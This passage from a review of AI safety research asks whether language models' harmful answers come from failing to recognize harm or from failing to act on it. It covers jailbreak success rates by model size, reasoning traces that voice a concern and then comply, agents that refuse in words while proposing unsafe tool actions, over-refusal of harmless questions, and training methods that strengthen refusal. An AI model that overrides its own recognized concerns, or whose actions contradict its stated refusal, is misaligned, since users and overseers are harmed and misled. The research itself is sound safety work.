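Recognition also varies between models of about the same size. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector that tracks a harm score from layer to layer at the last token of a prompt. They trained it separately on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 over eight test sets was 84.7% for Qwen3 8B, 86.3% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 89.3% for OLMo2 7B. On ToxicChat, one of the eight sets, F1 ranged from 62.7% to 74.6%. A gap of a few points between a small model and a large one from another family would therefore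 be weak evidence that size affects recognition.

Scores depended even more on the test set than on the model. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 62.7% on ToxicChat and 98.6% on HarmBench, a set of mostly explicit harmful requests. A larger model has almost no room to improve on a score that close to 100%, so any benefit of size should be easier to see on harder requests.

Schwarz's same-topic pairs are harder in this way, and they give some direct support for the premise. AUROC was about 0.07 higher in the larger Mistral model and about 0.05 higher in the larger Qwen model, although the Qwen comparison is less reliable because the smaller model was an altered version.

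### Failures on plain and adversarial requests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared failure rates in twelve models, ten of them from 2023 or 2024. Each model received 400 harmful requests from public test sets, once on their own and once inside published jailbreak prompts. A classifier judged whether each reply complied with the request.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak prompts | Increase in log-odds |
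|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 |
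| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, failures fell steeply with size in both conditions. The jailbreak prompts added 59 percentage points to the failure rate of the smallest Qwen model and 11 to that of the largest. This gap doesn't by itself show that the larger model is much better at resisting them, because percentage points are a poor comparison when models start from different rates. Pal used log-odds for this reason.

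The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A failure rate of 3% has odds of 3/97, or about 0.031. Adding 2.0 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4, to 0.23, or a failure rate of about 19%. A failure rate of 30% has odds of about 0.43. Adding 2.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 10, to 4.3, or a failure rate of about 81%. The first rate rises by 16 percentage points and the second by 51, even though the odds grow by similar factors.

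On this scale, the jailbreak prompts had a similar effect on all twelve models, adding between 1.7 and 2.9. The average was 2.33 for the six small models and 2.00 for the six larger ones. Classifier errors may explain this difference. If the classifier missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the corrected averages would be 2.59 and 2.56. The larger models did better under jailbreaks mainly because they started from a lower failure rate.

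These figures narrow the possible explanations, though they don't show which step failed. Suppose Qwen2.5 72B recognized at least 90% of the requests inside jailbreak prompts as harmful. Since it answered 12.6% of all the requests, it answered at most 14% of those it recognized. If the 0.5B model answered recognized requests at the same rate, it would have had to miss about two thirds of all requests to reach 70.8%, even if it answered every request it missed. So either the small model failed to recognize most of the harmful requests, or the large model was better at refusing those it recognized. The second possibility conflicts with Wedd's claim that models of every size comply at about the same rate once they recognize harm.

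In a small probe experiment in the same study, Pal measured how far apart refusals and compliant replies lay in the activations of two models. Jailbreak prompts reduced this distance by 77% in Qwen2.5 0.5B and by 41% in Phi-3.5-mini. But the probe learned to separate refusing from complying, not harmful from harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the smaller model lost its recognition of harm or only its tendency to refuse.

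The finding that larger models fail less often is fairly robust to classifier errors. The classifier agreed with a human reviewer less often on models with higher failure rates, partly because small models wrote more muddled replies. These made up 31.1% of replies from Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.4% from Qwen2.5 72B. Even if the classifier had wrongly counted every muddled reply as a harmful answer, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini would still have failed on about 40% of requests, compared with 16% for the larger ones.

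Size did not make the models' failures more even across subjects. Under jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 88.3% of cybercrime requests and 54.4% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 answered 14.8% and 6.3%, so the ratio between the two rates grew from 1.6 to 2.3. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is very uncertain because there were only about 80 requests per subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap between the two subjects.

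Other studies did not find that size helps. Pal notes that the HarmBench study found no relation between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another study, of models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of adversarial suffix attacks rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Pal's smallest models were much smaller than most in HarmBench, and Pal's jailbreak prompts were fixed, whereas a suffix attack searches for text that works on a given model.

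### A family that became less safe as it grew

Google's Gemma 3 models, released in 2025, also show the opposite trend. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested models on newly written harmful requests because developers may have trained their models on public test sets. It used 830 requests based on documented incidents involving AI and 938 reworded variants. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. The table shows three model families with more than one size.

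| Family | Unsafe replies, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 6.2% (1B), 8.6% (4B), 15.6% (12B), 14.5% (27B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.4% (4B), 1.3% (9B), 0.9% (27B), 1.4% (35B), 1.1% (122B) |
| GPT-oss | 2.9% (20B), 0.6% (120B) |

Failures rose with size in Gemma 3, stayed almost flat in Qwen3.5 and fell in GPT-oss. Comparisons within a family are more reliable than comparisons between families, because the published percentages by subject imply that the Gemma 3 models answered a somewhat different set of requests from the others. The trend in Gemma 3 was barely visible on older public tests, where the 1B model scored 93.3% for safety and the 27B model 92.2%.

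The researchers read replies to a separate set of adversarial prompts and found that the larger Gemma 3 model often warned about a request and then fulfilled it. In one example, a user asked how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for the user's mistake. The 27B model opened with a strong disclaimer and then gave detailed instructions, while the 1B model refused outright.

A reply in which the model writes that something is wrong and helps anyway looks like an execution failure. If that pattern explains the rise in unsafe replies, Gemma 3 is good evidence for the execution view. But Deniz and colleagues do not report how often the pattern occurred and did not look for it in the requests behind the 6.2% to 15.6% figures. The model may also have learned to attach warnings to sensitive subjects without judging each request.

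The small model's lower failure rate may also reflect limited ability. In a second example, about getting around content moderation, the 1B model did not refuse, but it gave only general, harmless advice, which the judge counted as safe. The 27B model gave specific techniques. On a separate test of factual questions, the 1B model avoided a false answer only 46.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the 27B model. A more capable model can therefore have a higher failure rate even if it recognizes harm and refuses just as often as a less capable one.

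### Size and spending on safety

Models of different sizes may also differ in how much their developers invested in safety. A company that can afford to train a very large model can probably afford more safety training and testing, and it has reason to concentrate that work on its most widely used models. A large model may then be safer because of the extra work, even if size itself makes no difference.

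Pal acknowledges that the larger models in the study were also newer or better aligned. Even the Llama comparison mixes two generations, since the small models are version 3.2 and the large one is version 3.1. The exceptions to the trend suggest that training matters a lot. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, failed on 25.4% of requests in jailbreak prompts, less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, the oldest model in the study, failed on 41.0% despite having 47 billion parameters, though it uses only about 13 billion of them for each token.

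Pal also ran most of the small models locally in compressed form but reached the larger ones through hosting services. Compression can change how often a model refuses, and a hosting service may add its own filters. Sampling settings, which affect a model's word choice, also differed. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences affected the results.

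Deniz and colleagues found large differences between developers. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe replies to 48.3% of requests, compared with 0.9% for Qwen3.5 27B, a model less than half its size. But Qwen3.5 models also answered only 78% to 84% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. A developer can reduce harmful answers from a model of any size by making it refuse sensitive requests more often, without improving its recognition of harm.

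The same confound affects Wedd's result. If larger models received more safety training but were still no more likely to refuse after noticing harm, the extra training may have had little effect on that step, or something about larger size may have offset its benefit. Separating these explanations would require models of several sizes trained on the same safety data.

### Average recognition and recognition on failures

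Even a very high average recognition rate doesn't show whether a model recognized the harm in the requests it answered. If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and recognizes nearly all of them as harmful, the ones it answers could still be those it missed.

| | Requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognized | 980 | 5 |
| Harm not recognized | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

This model recognizes 98% of harmful requests and rarely answers the ones it recognizes. Three quarters of its failures are therefore comprehension failures, which come from the few harmful requests it misses.

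The failure formula can be rewritten as a ratio. Let R be the share of harmful requests that the model recognizes, a the probability that it answers a recognized request, and b the probability that it answers an unrecognized one. Then

execution failures / comprehension failures = R / (1 − R) × a / b

In the example, R / (1 − R) is 980/20, or 49. The model answers 0.51% of the harmful requests it recognizes (a) and 75% of those it doesn't (b), so b is 147 times a. The ratio of execution failures to comprehension failures is therefore 49/147, or one to three. At these rates, execution failures would be the majority only if the model recognized more than 99.3% of harmful requests.

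Better recognition increases the share of execution failures only if the model does not also become much better at acting on what it recognizes. If a, the failure rate on recognized harmful requests, falls fast enough relative to b, the failure rate on unrecognized ones, the share of comprehension failures grows even while recognition improves. We can therefore infer little about a model's failures from the fact that it recognizes 98% of harmful requests unless we also estimate a and b.

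Han and colleagues measured models' understanding and behavior on the same requests. No open model understood more than about half of the harmful requests. The table shows two open models from the same family, the two open models that understood the most, and the two closed models.

| Model | Understood, all requests | Answered unsafely when understood | Answered unsafely when not understood | Understood, among unsafe answers |
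|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 31% | 77% | 91% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 47% | 70% | 82% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 37% | 70% | 33% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 51% | 70% | 85% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 75% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 12% | 35% | 62% |

All nine models tested this way understood the request less often when they gave an unsafe answer than they did across all requests. The gap was only 3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, because it answered most requests whether it understood them or not. The gap was 21 points in Muse Spark 1.2, whose replies depended much more on whether it had understood the request.

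Gemini 3 Flash fits the execution view well, since it gave unsafe answers to half of the requests it understood. Muse Spark answered only 12% of the requests it understood, which shows that a model with strong recognition doesn't have to keep failing to act on it.

Muse Spark understood 12 percentage points more requests than Gemini, but in both models 62% of unsafe answers were to requests the model had understood. Muse Spark's better recognition raised that share, and its higher refusal rate on requests it understood lowered it by about the same amount. If Muse Spark answered half as many of the requests it understood and nothing else changed, most of its remaining failures would be on requests it did not understand.

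The two Qwen models are the only pair in the test that differ mainly in size, and their results are much as the argument predicts. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, comprehension failures fell from 62.6% to 43.6% of all requests, while execution failures rose from 24.0% to 33.0%. Execution failures rose because the larger model understood many more requests, even though it answered a slightly smaller share of those it understood.

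However, the measure of understanding combines two judgments that moved in opposite directions. The 7B model identified the harm in 69.2% of requests, up from 37.4%, but correctly named the intended action in 61.8%, down from 75.3%. The combined figure may therefore understate the improvement in its recognition of harm.

### Closed frontier models

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so they rely on the models' replies and on answers to direct questions. A refusal can be ambiguous, because the provider may have blocked the request with a separate filter. The developers do not publish parameter counts for the closed models in these studies, so outsiders can't attribute a difference between two of them to size.

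In the tests by Meguimtsop and Acuna, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, complied with requests it had identified as misconduct about twelve times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. This difference and the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark suggest that there is no typical rate at which closed models act on harm they recognize.

Deniz and colleagues tested closed models on both their new harmful requests and harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

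| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4 | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7% | 32.2% |

Claude 3.5, another 2024 model, gave the fewest unsafe replies but refused about a third of the harmless questions, so part of its safety may come from refusing sensitive subjects in general. That explanation fits Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 less well, because both had low rates of both errors. They must have distinguished most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones, either by recognizing the harm or by relying on cues that usually accompany it. But the published rates do not show whether GPT-5 recognized the harm in the 3.1% of requests that it answered unsafely.

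## Reasoning models and agents that name a risk and proceed

Some models write in their reasoning trace that a request is dangerous and then comply with it. These cases look like execution failures. They also avoid a weakness of asking about harm in a separate prompt, because the same run produces both the concern and the answer. But they support the execution view only if researchers classify the trace and the answer correctly and the written concern reflects the recognition of harm that influences the answer.

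### How often models voice a concern and comply

Wedd's claim about model size comes from the Failure-First project, which publishes its own reports without peer review. The project has 132,416 results from adversarial tests, but only 2,554 of the results in its main analysis include a reasoning trace. Two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek R1 1.5B, produced about 60% of those traces. Models with more than 70 billion parameters produced 188 of them.

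The project claims that larger models voice a concern two to three times as often as small ones but override it at about the same rate. The claim about voicing concerns rests on a single increase, from 24% of traces in models below 2 billion parameters to 65% in models with 3 to 9 billion. The share then fell to 56% at 12 to 30 billion and 51% above 70 billion.

Part of that jump may come from a difference in vocabulary. The smallest models rarely write phrases such as "must refuse", and according to the project, their traces can show awareness of harm by naming a dangerous substance without calling it dangerous. A keyword search would miss that. A search is also more likely to find a match in a longer trace.

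The second half does not hold under Wedd's own definition, which gives the highest override rate for the smallest models. The pattern is stronger in an earlier Failure-First report on the same 2,554 traces. Adding up its counts by model gives override rates of 83% below 2 billion parameters, 40% between 4 and 30 billion, and 45% at 120 billion or more. Very small models therefore seem worse at acting on a concern, with no clear trend above that size.

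The table by model size also seems to leave out much of the data on large models. It contains 66 cases in which a model above 70 billion parameters voiced a concern and then either complied or refused. The project's per-model lists contain at least 146 such cases from models with 120 billion parameters or more. The missing cases may be among the 444 traces with no recorded model size.

Differences between large models are much greater than those between size groups. In the later analysis, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, complied in 63% of the cases where it voiced a concern and then either complied or refused. Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion, did so in 21%. But even the figures for a single model change from one report to the next:

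| Override rate | First count | Recount of the same traces | Larger set of 4,886 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 57.0% | 43.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek | 55.3% | 63.3% | 25.0% |
| StepFun | 31.9% | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.4% | 21.3% | 0.4% |

The last column comes from Failure First's later synthesis, which divides by all traces that show awareness of harm, so it is not fully comparable with the others. The first two columns use the same traces and the same formula, but regrading cut the number of replies that the project counted as compliant from 1,620 to 801. A difference of a few percentage points between size groups therefore means little.

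The sample cases in the earlier report suggest why the grading matters so much. The report prints eight traces in which the model supposedly said it would refuse and then complied. In three of them, the reply was a plain refusal. In a fourth, the model proved a mathematical theorem and refused the illegal half of the request. In a fifth, about emergency treatment for an allergic reaction, the phrase "must not" referred to the model claiming to have acted physically. Two more replies came from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and began with placeholder text or broken code. In the only case that clearly fits the description, DeepSeek R1 told a self-described pharmacology student how to make a drug.

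The project's checks of its method also gave different results. A manual review of 20 cases found that the method had flagged about 90% correctly, while a later check of 50 cases by another model found 64%. The keyword search can count "this is not harmful" as a detected concern.

### Whether reasoning makes the failure more likely

The later Failure-First analysis concludes that reasoning helps models talk themselves into complying. Its "reasoning models" complied 69.7% of the time after voicing a concern, compared with 39.0% for the others. The earlier report concluded that reasoning seemed to help models act on their concerns. It relied instead on the share of compliant replies whose traces contained a concern, which was 19.0% for reasoning models and 29.4% for the others.

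Both reports contain both patterns, so their disagreement comes from emphasizing different fractions. The override rate is closer to the probability that a model answers a request given that it recognized the harm, P(answer | recognized). The other fraction also depends on how many requests a model answers without voicing concern, so it can fall simply because the model misses more harm.

The counts for the "reasoning" group exactly match those of the DeepSeek R1 models, so both figures compare DeepSeek R1 with all the other models. The other group includes models such as Qwen3 and GPT-oss that also reason before they answer. Every reply in the data came with a trace, so neither figure compares reasoning with no reasoning.

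Traces that voiced a concern and ended in compliance averaged 1,302 tokens, compared with 588 for those that voiced a concern and ended in refusal. The project interprets the extra length as the model persuading itself. But traces that led to compliance without any concern averaged 1,086 tokens, so most of the difference may come from planning an answer, which a refusal hardly requires.

A similar problem affects the finding that 88.3% of the override traces contained a word such as "but" or "however" after the concern. Those words are common in any long reasoning. The project counted them only in traces that ended in compliance, so the figure does not show whether they are less common in traces that ended in refusal.

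Taken at face value, the data still fit one part of the argument from model size. Of the 801 compliant replies in the recount, 274 (34%) followed a voiced concern. That share was 24% for the mostly very small models that the project ran locally, 54% for Nvidia's models and 59% for OpenAI's. Better recognition alone would produce this shift toward execution failures, though the grading errors make its size uncertain.

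### A refusal signal that drops at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, measured activations throughout the trace instead of searching for keywords. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to estimate the probability that a model would refuse, which they called the refusal score. They applied the probe to each token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

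In reasoning models with poor safety records, the score rose, stayed high through most of the trace, and fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are mostly fixed formatting that marks the end of the reasoning. Before the drop, the scores were about as high as in safer models from the same families. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose as the reasoning ended.

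Yin and colleagues then looked for the source of the drop among the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention module. They calculated what each head alone would add to the residual stream and applied the probe's weights to the result. A few heads, mostly in later layers, pushed the score strongly away from refusal.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to about 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and to 38% and 19% of adversarial requests from WildJailbreak. Switching off 3% of their attention heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. The edit gave the models no new information about harm, so the result supports the execution view. But the researchers measured its effect on harmful requests, and an edit that made the models refuse all requests more often would also lower the attack success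 rate.

They describe the high probe scores during reasoning as a sign that the models recognized the harm. The evidence is less direct, because the probe was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. A high score could mean that the model intended to refuse or only that it was writing about a dangerous subject. A further test on JailbreakBench does not distinguish between these explanations, since its requests are openly harmful too.

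The probe's score falls at the end of reasoning in the less safe models, but shows little or no drop in safer ones. This difference suggests that something about refusal changes there, even if the level of the score during reasoning is hard to interpret. If the probe tracked only the subject, the score might fall because the formatting tokens at the end carry less of the subject. That can't be the whole explanation, since safer models also end their reasoning with such tokens.

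These results are compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that refusal writing is weak during reasoning and jumps at the start of the answer, because a probe could detect an intention to refuse before the model puts it into words. In both studies, the end of the reasoning is important for refusal.

When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. More reasoning therefore made these models less safe, whereas greater reasoning effort made GPT-oss-20b safer when it had to infer the harm from scattered fragments. A likely reason is that models can recognize obvious harm with little reasoning, so extra reasoning mostly gives them more opportunity to abandon a refusal. When the harm is hidden, they may need the reasoning to find it.

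### Whether the written concern drives the answer

A trace is text the model generates, and it may not describe the computation that determines the answer. Earlier studies found such mismatches, which Yin and colleagues cite as a reason to examine activations. A concern in a trace could be a phrase that safety training taught the model to write about certain subjects, or it could be an accurate assessment that has little influence on the reply.

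Chowdhury and colleagues provide some evidence that a refusal can weaken before the reasoning trace begins. They repeated their tests on Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, and the model still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench and 87.9% of HarmBench requests placed inside a roleplay prompt. The difference between harmful and harmless requests remained substantial at the request but was much weaker just before the trace started.

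In that experiment, the weakening came before the model began to reason, while Yin and colleagues found a drop near the end of the reasoning. The two studies measured different signals, and both could be right for their prompts. If the roleplay prompt had already made refusal unlikely, a concern that appeared later in the trace would have had to reverse that effect for the model to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues allowed the model a different number of tokens when it reasoned, so their experiment does not show whether reasoning made a harmful answer more or less likely.

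A concern written in the reasoning trace is still better evidence of recognition than a correct answer to a separate question, because the written assessment is available to the model as it generates its answer. A trace without a concern is weaker evidence that the model failed to recognize the harm, since the model's activations may still represent the harm. Reasoning traces can therefore show that some execution failures occur, but counting every trace without a concern as a comprehension failure probably overestimates how common those failures are.

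### Risks that the model judges acceptable

A model may also name a risk, weigh it, and conclude that it should help. In its trace about the drug, DeepSeek R1 recognized the risk but judged the request acceptable because the user had an academic interest and the supplied sources already contained the information. It then planned an answer with warnings.

This is an execution failure in the four-cell grid, but neither the comprehension view nor the execution view explains it well. The model recognized the harm but never decided to refuse, either because it misjudged what its policy allows or because its developers never taught it a policy that covered the case.

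If developers trained the model to refuse whenever it noticed a risk, it would also refuse many legitimate questions about drugs, weapons and computer security. The model needs to judge better which reasons justify helping, and this training would not teach it that.

The justifications in the Failure-First traces suggest that such cases are common, although the project identified the justifications by keyword. Of the 274 override traces, 81% referred to what the user had asked for, 36% to someone's authority, 27% to a fictional setting and 21% to an educational purpose. Only 3% played down the risk itself. Some of these would be good reasons in other circumstances, since a novelist or a student can legitimately need information about crime.

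The later synthesis describes prompts that demand output in a strict format. In about two thirds of the override traces, the model wrote that its job was to follow the format, not to judge the content. This is a mistake about its responsibilities, and it can occur even when the model fully understands the harm.

When a model writes in its trace that it must refuse and then complies, the failure is closer to a pure execution failure. Such strong phrases appeared in 96 of the 274 override traces (35%). Among the traces with these phrases that ended in either compliance or refusal, models with 12 to 30 billion parameters complied in 13 of 47 (28%), and models above 70 billion complied in 15 of 44 (34%). These counts are small, and the true rates are probably lower because some of the sample cases counted as compliance were really refusals.

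When a model writes in its reasoning that it must refuse, that may not be its final decision. In one trace, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote that it must refuse to give instructions for credit card fraud. It then considered that the user wanted a realistic scene for a novel, and complied. One could read this as the model failing to act on its decision, or as the model changing its decision for a bad reason.

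### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

An agent is a system in which a model can use tools, for example to run commands or change records, so its text and its actions can contradict each other. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested agents built on several state-of-the-art models and found that agents wrote refusals that followed the policy while still proposing unsafe actions through their tools.

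An evaluator who read only the conversation would have counted these agents as safe. Even when the system was blocked from carrying out the actions, the agents sometimes still proposed them after refusing. Yu and colleagues conclude that when no unsafe action takes place, the reason may be an outside restriction rather than consistency in the model's own behavior.

This contradiction is sharper than those in most reasoning traces, because the model has told the user that it will not help, which goes further than naming a risk. Yu and colleagues call it "cognitive-action decoupling", which suggests that the refusal reflects what the model knows and the action departs from it. But the refusal and the tool call are both outputs, so a contradiction between them shows that the model does not control them consistently. It does not show whether the model recognized the specific harm.

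Mismatched generalization is one possible cause. If safety training consisted mostly of conversations, a model could learn to write a refusal without learning to withhold the corresponding tool call. This explanation fits the earlier finding that models connected to tools keep much of their information about harmfulness but refuse less robustly. Such a model might fully recognize the harm, or it might have learned that certain requests call for refusal wording, with little grasp of what its action would do.

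For agents, the "harmful answer" column of the grid therefore has to include harmful actions as well as harmful text. An agent that recognizes a hazard and refuses in words, but proposes the action anyway, counts as an execution failure. Scoring only its words would count this as an informed refusal and so underestimate how often agents go ahead with requests they recognize as harmful.

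## What the claim recommends for training, and what training results show

If most remaining failures are execution failures, developers should train a model to refuse more reliably when it recognizes harm, rather than change what it knows. This should reduce harmful answers without increasing over-refusal, because the model already has a signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On the rival views, developers should teach the model more about what is harmful, either in addition to this training or instead of it. They could also teach it what its policy requires or limit what it can do.

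### Training harm and refusal signals together

HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues for linking harmfulness to refusal, works as follows:

1. Extract four directions. These are the harmfulness and refusal directions for requests, computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, the harmfulness direction for replies, and a refusal direction for replies, which is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies.
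2. Choose the layers to train. The best layers are those where harmfulness and refusal point in different directions, but where each direction for requests resembles its counterpart for replies. Training starts with two layers and grows to four.
3. Train the model to produce both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones.
4. Recompute the directions every 200 steps, because training changes the activations that they came from. The new direction is 70% the old one and 30% a freshly extracted one, rescaled to length one.

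The training loss, which the model learns to minimize, uses two cosine similarities. Let p_harm be the similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between the activation just before the reply and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Each term is zero once the similarity reaches the margin of 0.5 and grows as the similarity falls below it. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes any positive similarity. Matching losses apply to the replies.

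The training objective has two other terms. One rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, as in ordinary refusal training. The other penalizes any change in the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests, to preserve its abilities, and has ten times the weight of each of the other terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the training adjusts added parameters equal to about 1% of the model's size.

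A judge then scored replies to four types of jailbreak from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Chua and colleagues rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1 and called it an attack success rate. A result of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful or that every reply scored 2, the score for a warning or general information. The table therefore calls it a harm score. The harmless requests come from XSTest and CoCoNot.

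| Model | Harm score, all jailbreaks | Harm score, code prompts | XSTest requests refused | CoCoNot requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

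The average harm score fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. Average performance on five tests of general ability changed by at most 1.3 percentage points in any of the four models. In the smaller models, over-refusal fell on three of the four measures, much as the execution view predicts. In the larger models, over-refusal rose on both test sets, most on CoCoNot in Qwen2.5 72B, so part of their improvement may come from refusing more in general.

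RepBend, another training method that Chua and colleagues tested, reduced the harm score of Qwen2.5 7B to 0.019, but the model then refused every harmless request in both sets.

The four types of jailbreak were rewording, persuasion, nested fiction and code. They did not include persona prompts, which had looked most like execution failures in the researchers' earlier analysis. Training did move their activations toward those for openly harmful requests, but the results don't show how much less often persona prompts succeeded.

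### The failures that remained

Code prompts account for 95% of the remaining harm score in Llama 3.1 70B and 74% in Qwen2.5 72B. In the smaller models, these prompts had produced little harmfulness or refusal signal before the reply. This fits the comprehension view, since strengthening the link from recognition to refusal can't help when the model doesn't recognize the harm. But the larger models may process code prompts differently from the smaller ones.

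The missing signal may also not be the reason that training worked poorly on these prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that their loss has little effect on activations that have almost no component along the directions. The mathematics suggests otherwise. If p is the cosine similarity between an activation h and a direction, the size of its gradient with respect to h is

√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

This is largest when p is 0, so the loss would have a strong effect on a code prompt if the training data contained one. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the code prompts used in the test and perhaps few like them. In that case, the training did not generalize to an unfamiliar format, and training on harmful requests in that format might help. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when extracting the directions.

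### What each part of HARC contributes

HARC includes ordinary refusal training, so its overall results do not show what the directions add to that training. Chua and colleagues tested the parts separately on three of the four types of jailbreak. The table shows the harm scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last column.

| Training | Rewording | Persuasion | Code | Average | Over-refusal |
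|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 10.9% |
| Refusal training only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 0.180 | 23.9% |
| Refusal training and preservation | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.233 | 6.5% |
| The same, plus directions at the request | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.120 | 3.9% |
| The same, plus directions in the reply | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.113 | 7.8% |
| Full HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.120 | 3.5% |

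Refusal training alone achieved 84% of the full method's reduction in harm score in Llama and 70% in Qwen2.5 7B. But it more than doubled over-refusal in both models and raised the harm score for code prompts. Adding the preservation term reduced over-refusal but weakened the protection somewhat. Adding the losses based on directions then improved both. In Qwen, they cut the average harm score from 0.400 to 0.173 and over-refusal from 9.6% to 2.6%.

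A lower harm score together with less over-refusal is what the execution view predicts. However, HARC does not train only the step from recognition to refusal, because its loss also rewards a stronger harmfulness signal. Consider two harmful requests:

| | p_harm | p_ref | Loss from recognition | Loss from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized but not refused | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Not recognized | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

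When the model does not recognize a request as harmful, most of the loss comes from the recognition term, so training on that request would mainly teach the model to represent such requests as harmful. This seems to have happened with reworded prompts, whose activations moved into the region of openly harmful requests. HARC is therefore closer to what the both-kinds view recommends.

The loss also does not directly link recognition to refusal. It adds the recognition and refusal terms together, so it pushes the model to refuse equally hard however strongly the model registers harm. Training may still create a link, since the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers.

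The results on code prompts also only partly support the explanation for training at two positions. Chua and colleagues intended the loss on the reply to catch harm that the model misses in the request. In Llama, training on the reply gave the lowest harm score for code prompts, but training on the request also reduced the score. In Qwen, training on the request worked better than training on the reply (harm scores of 0.270 and 0.330). Some of these gaps may be noise, because each test used 100 requests and the comparison used one training run per version.

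### Protecting refusal during later fine-tuning

Further training can quickly undo HARC. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama 3.1 8B to its original behavior. A model with ordinary refusal training reverted about as quickly. Chua and colleagues suggest that changing only a small part of the model's activations makes HARC easy to undo and also lets it preserve other abilities.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, address this problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Their method, SafeHold, requires the company to choose eight harmful requests and one standard refusal in advance. Every training update then minimizes

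L = L_customer + 0.6 × L_anchor + 1.0 × L_refusal

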